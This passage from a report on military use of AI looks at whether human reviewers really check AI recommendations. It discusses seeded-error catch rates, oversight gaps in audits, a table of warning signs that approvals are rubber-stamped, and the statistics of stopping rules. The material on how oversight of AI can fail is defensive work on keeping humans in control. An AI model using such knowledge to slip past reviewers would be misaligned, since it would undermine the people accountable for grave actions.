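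Neither official account gives the number of unusable options that operators rejected, which an inspector would want to know. Henley reports that operators' trust rose steadily and that the team observed no hallucinations. If hallucinations were that rare, operators had few chances to catch one, and deliberately planted errors would have given them more chances to catch mistakes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance wing collected data on operators and their workload in the second sprint, so it may know more than the service has released.

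A British and American trial in October 2025 tested how willing military medics were to delegate triage decisions to a "medic" who shared their priorities, without telling them it was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design but gives no results. The trial couldn't have measured a catch rate, because the organisers chose dilemmas with no correct answer. The West Point experiment comes nearer to measuring one, but it tested cadets, not cyber reviewers.

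The main public audit is the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), which covers guidance, implementation and oversight but not how well reviewers perform. Six of the ten project officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reported. The Pentagon had 378 AI uses in February 2026, when the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. By April, 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Three people couldn't test the reviewers for 378 AI uses, so for now the services would have to do any such testing themselves.

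### Warning signs and when to stop

Between tests, the inspector and the unit need signs that are easy to see and a response that they agreed in advance.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve faster than anyone could read the evidence | Mark those approvals "unchecked", send grave actions to another reviewer and shorten the queue |
| The supplier updates the model and nobody repeats the test | Return to the tested version, or let the new one only describe the situation until it passes |
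| The catch rate on seeded errors falls below the pass mark | Test again within days; if the result holds, stop taking the AI's proposals for that type of action |
| Reviewers refuse nothing in 500 recommendations | Audit a random sample of the approvals |
| Dozens of approvals give the same reason word for word | Ask the reviewers to explain several of the cases from the records |
| Superiors overrule nearly every refusal | Have someone outside the unit judge the refused cases |
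| Decision records are missing or incomplete | Hold further approvals of that type until the log works, except in a defined emergency |

Some of these signs can appear even when people are really making the decisions. If the AI is right 92% of the time, 500 recommendations should contain about 40 errors, and a unit that refused none has missed them all. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, there may have been nothing to refuse. An audit of the recommendations can show which case applies, but ordering the unit to refuse more of them would not.

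Chance alone can also trigger a stopping rule. Suppose a unit must catch at least 12 of 20 seeded errors each month. Reviewers who catch 70% on average would still miss that target in about one month in nine, while reviewers whose rate has dropped to 40% would miss it 94% of the time. If the unit stops only after two failures in a row, good reviewers would trigger the rule about 1% of the time and poor ones 89%. The repeat test should follow quickly, because waiting another month would let poor reviewers keep approving real actions.

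Stopping shouldn't mean switching everything off, since people may do worse without the tool. In the logistics-network case, the force could let narrow pre-authorised isolation continue for office computers while officers decide without the AI what to do about the ally's link. A commander under attack may want to keep using the AI's proposals despite a failed test. The rule can allow this for a day at a time if the commander signs for it and the record states that the action went ahead without effective review.

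The Cipher Brief's opinion article argues that when reviewers can't verify the AI's work, the force should slow the system or narrow its task until they can, or else admit that the decision is effectively autonomous and design the controls for that. The force can take either course for office computers, but for the server abroad it has to slow the system or narrow its task, because standing orders don't cover the strike.
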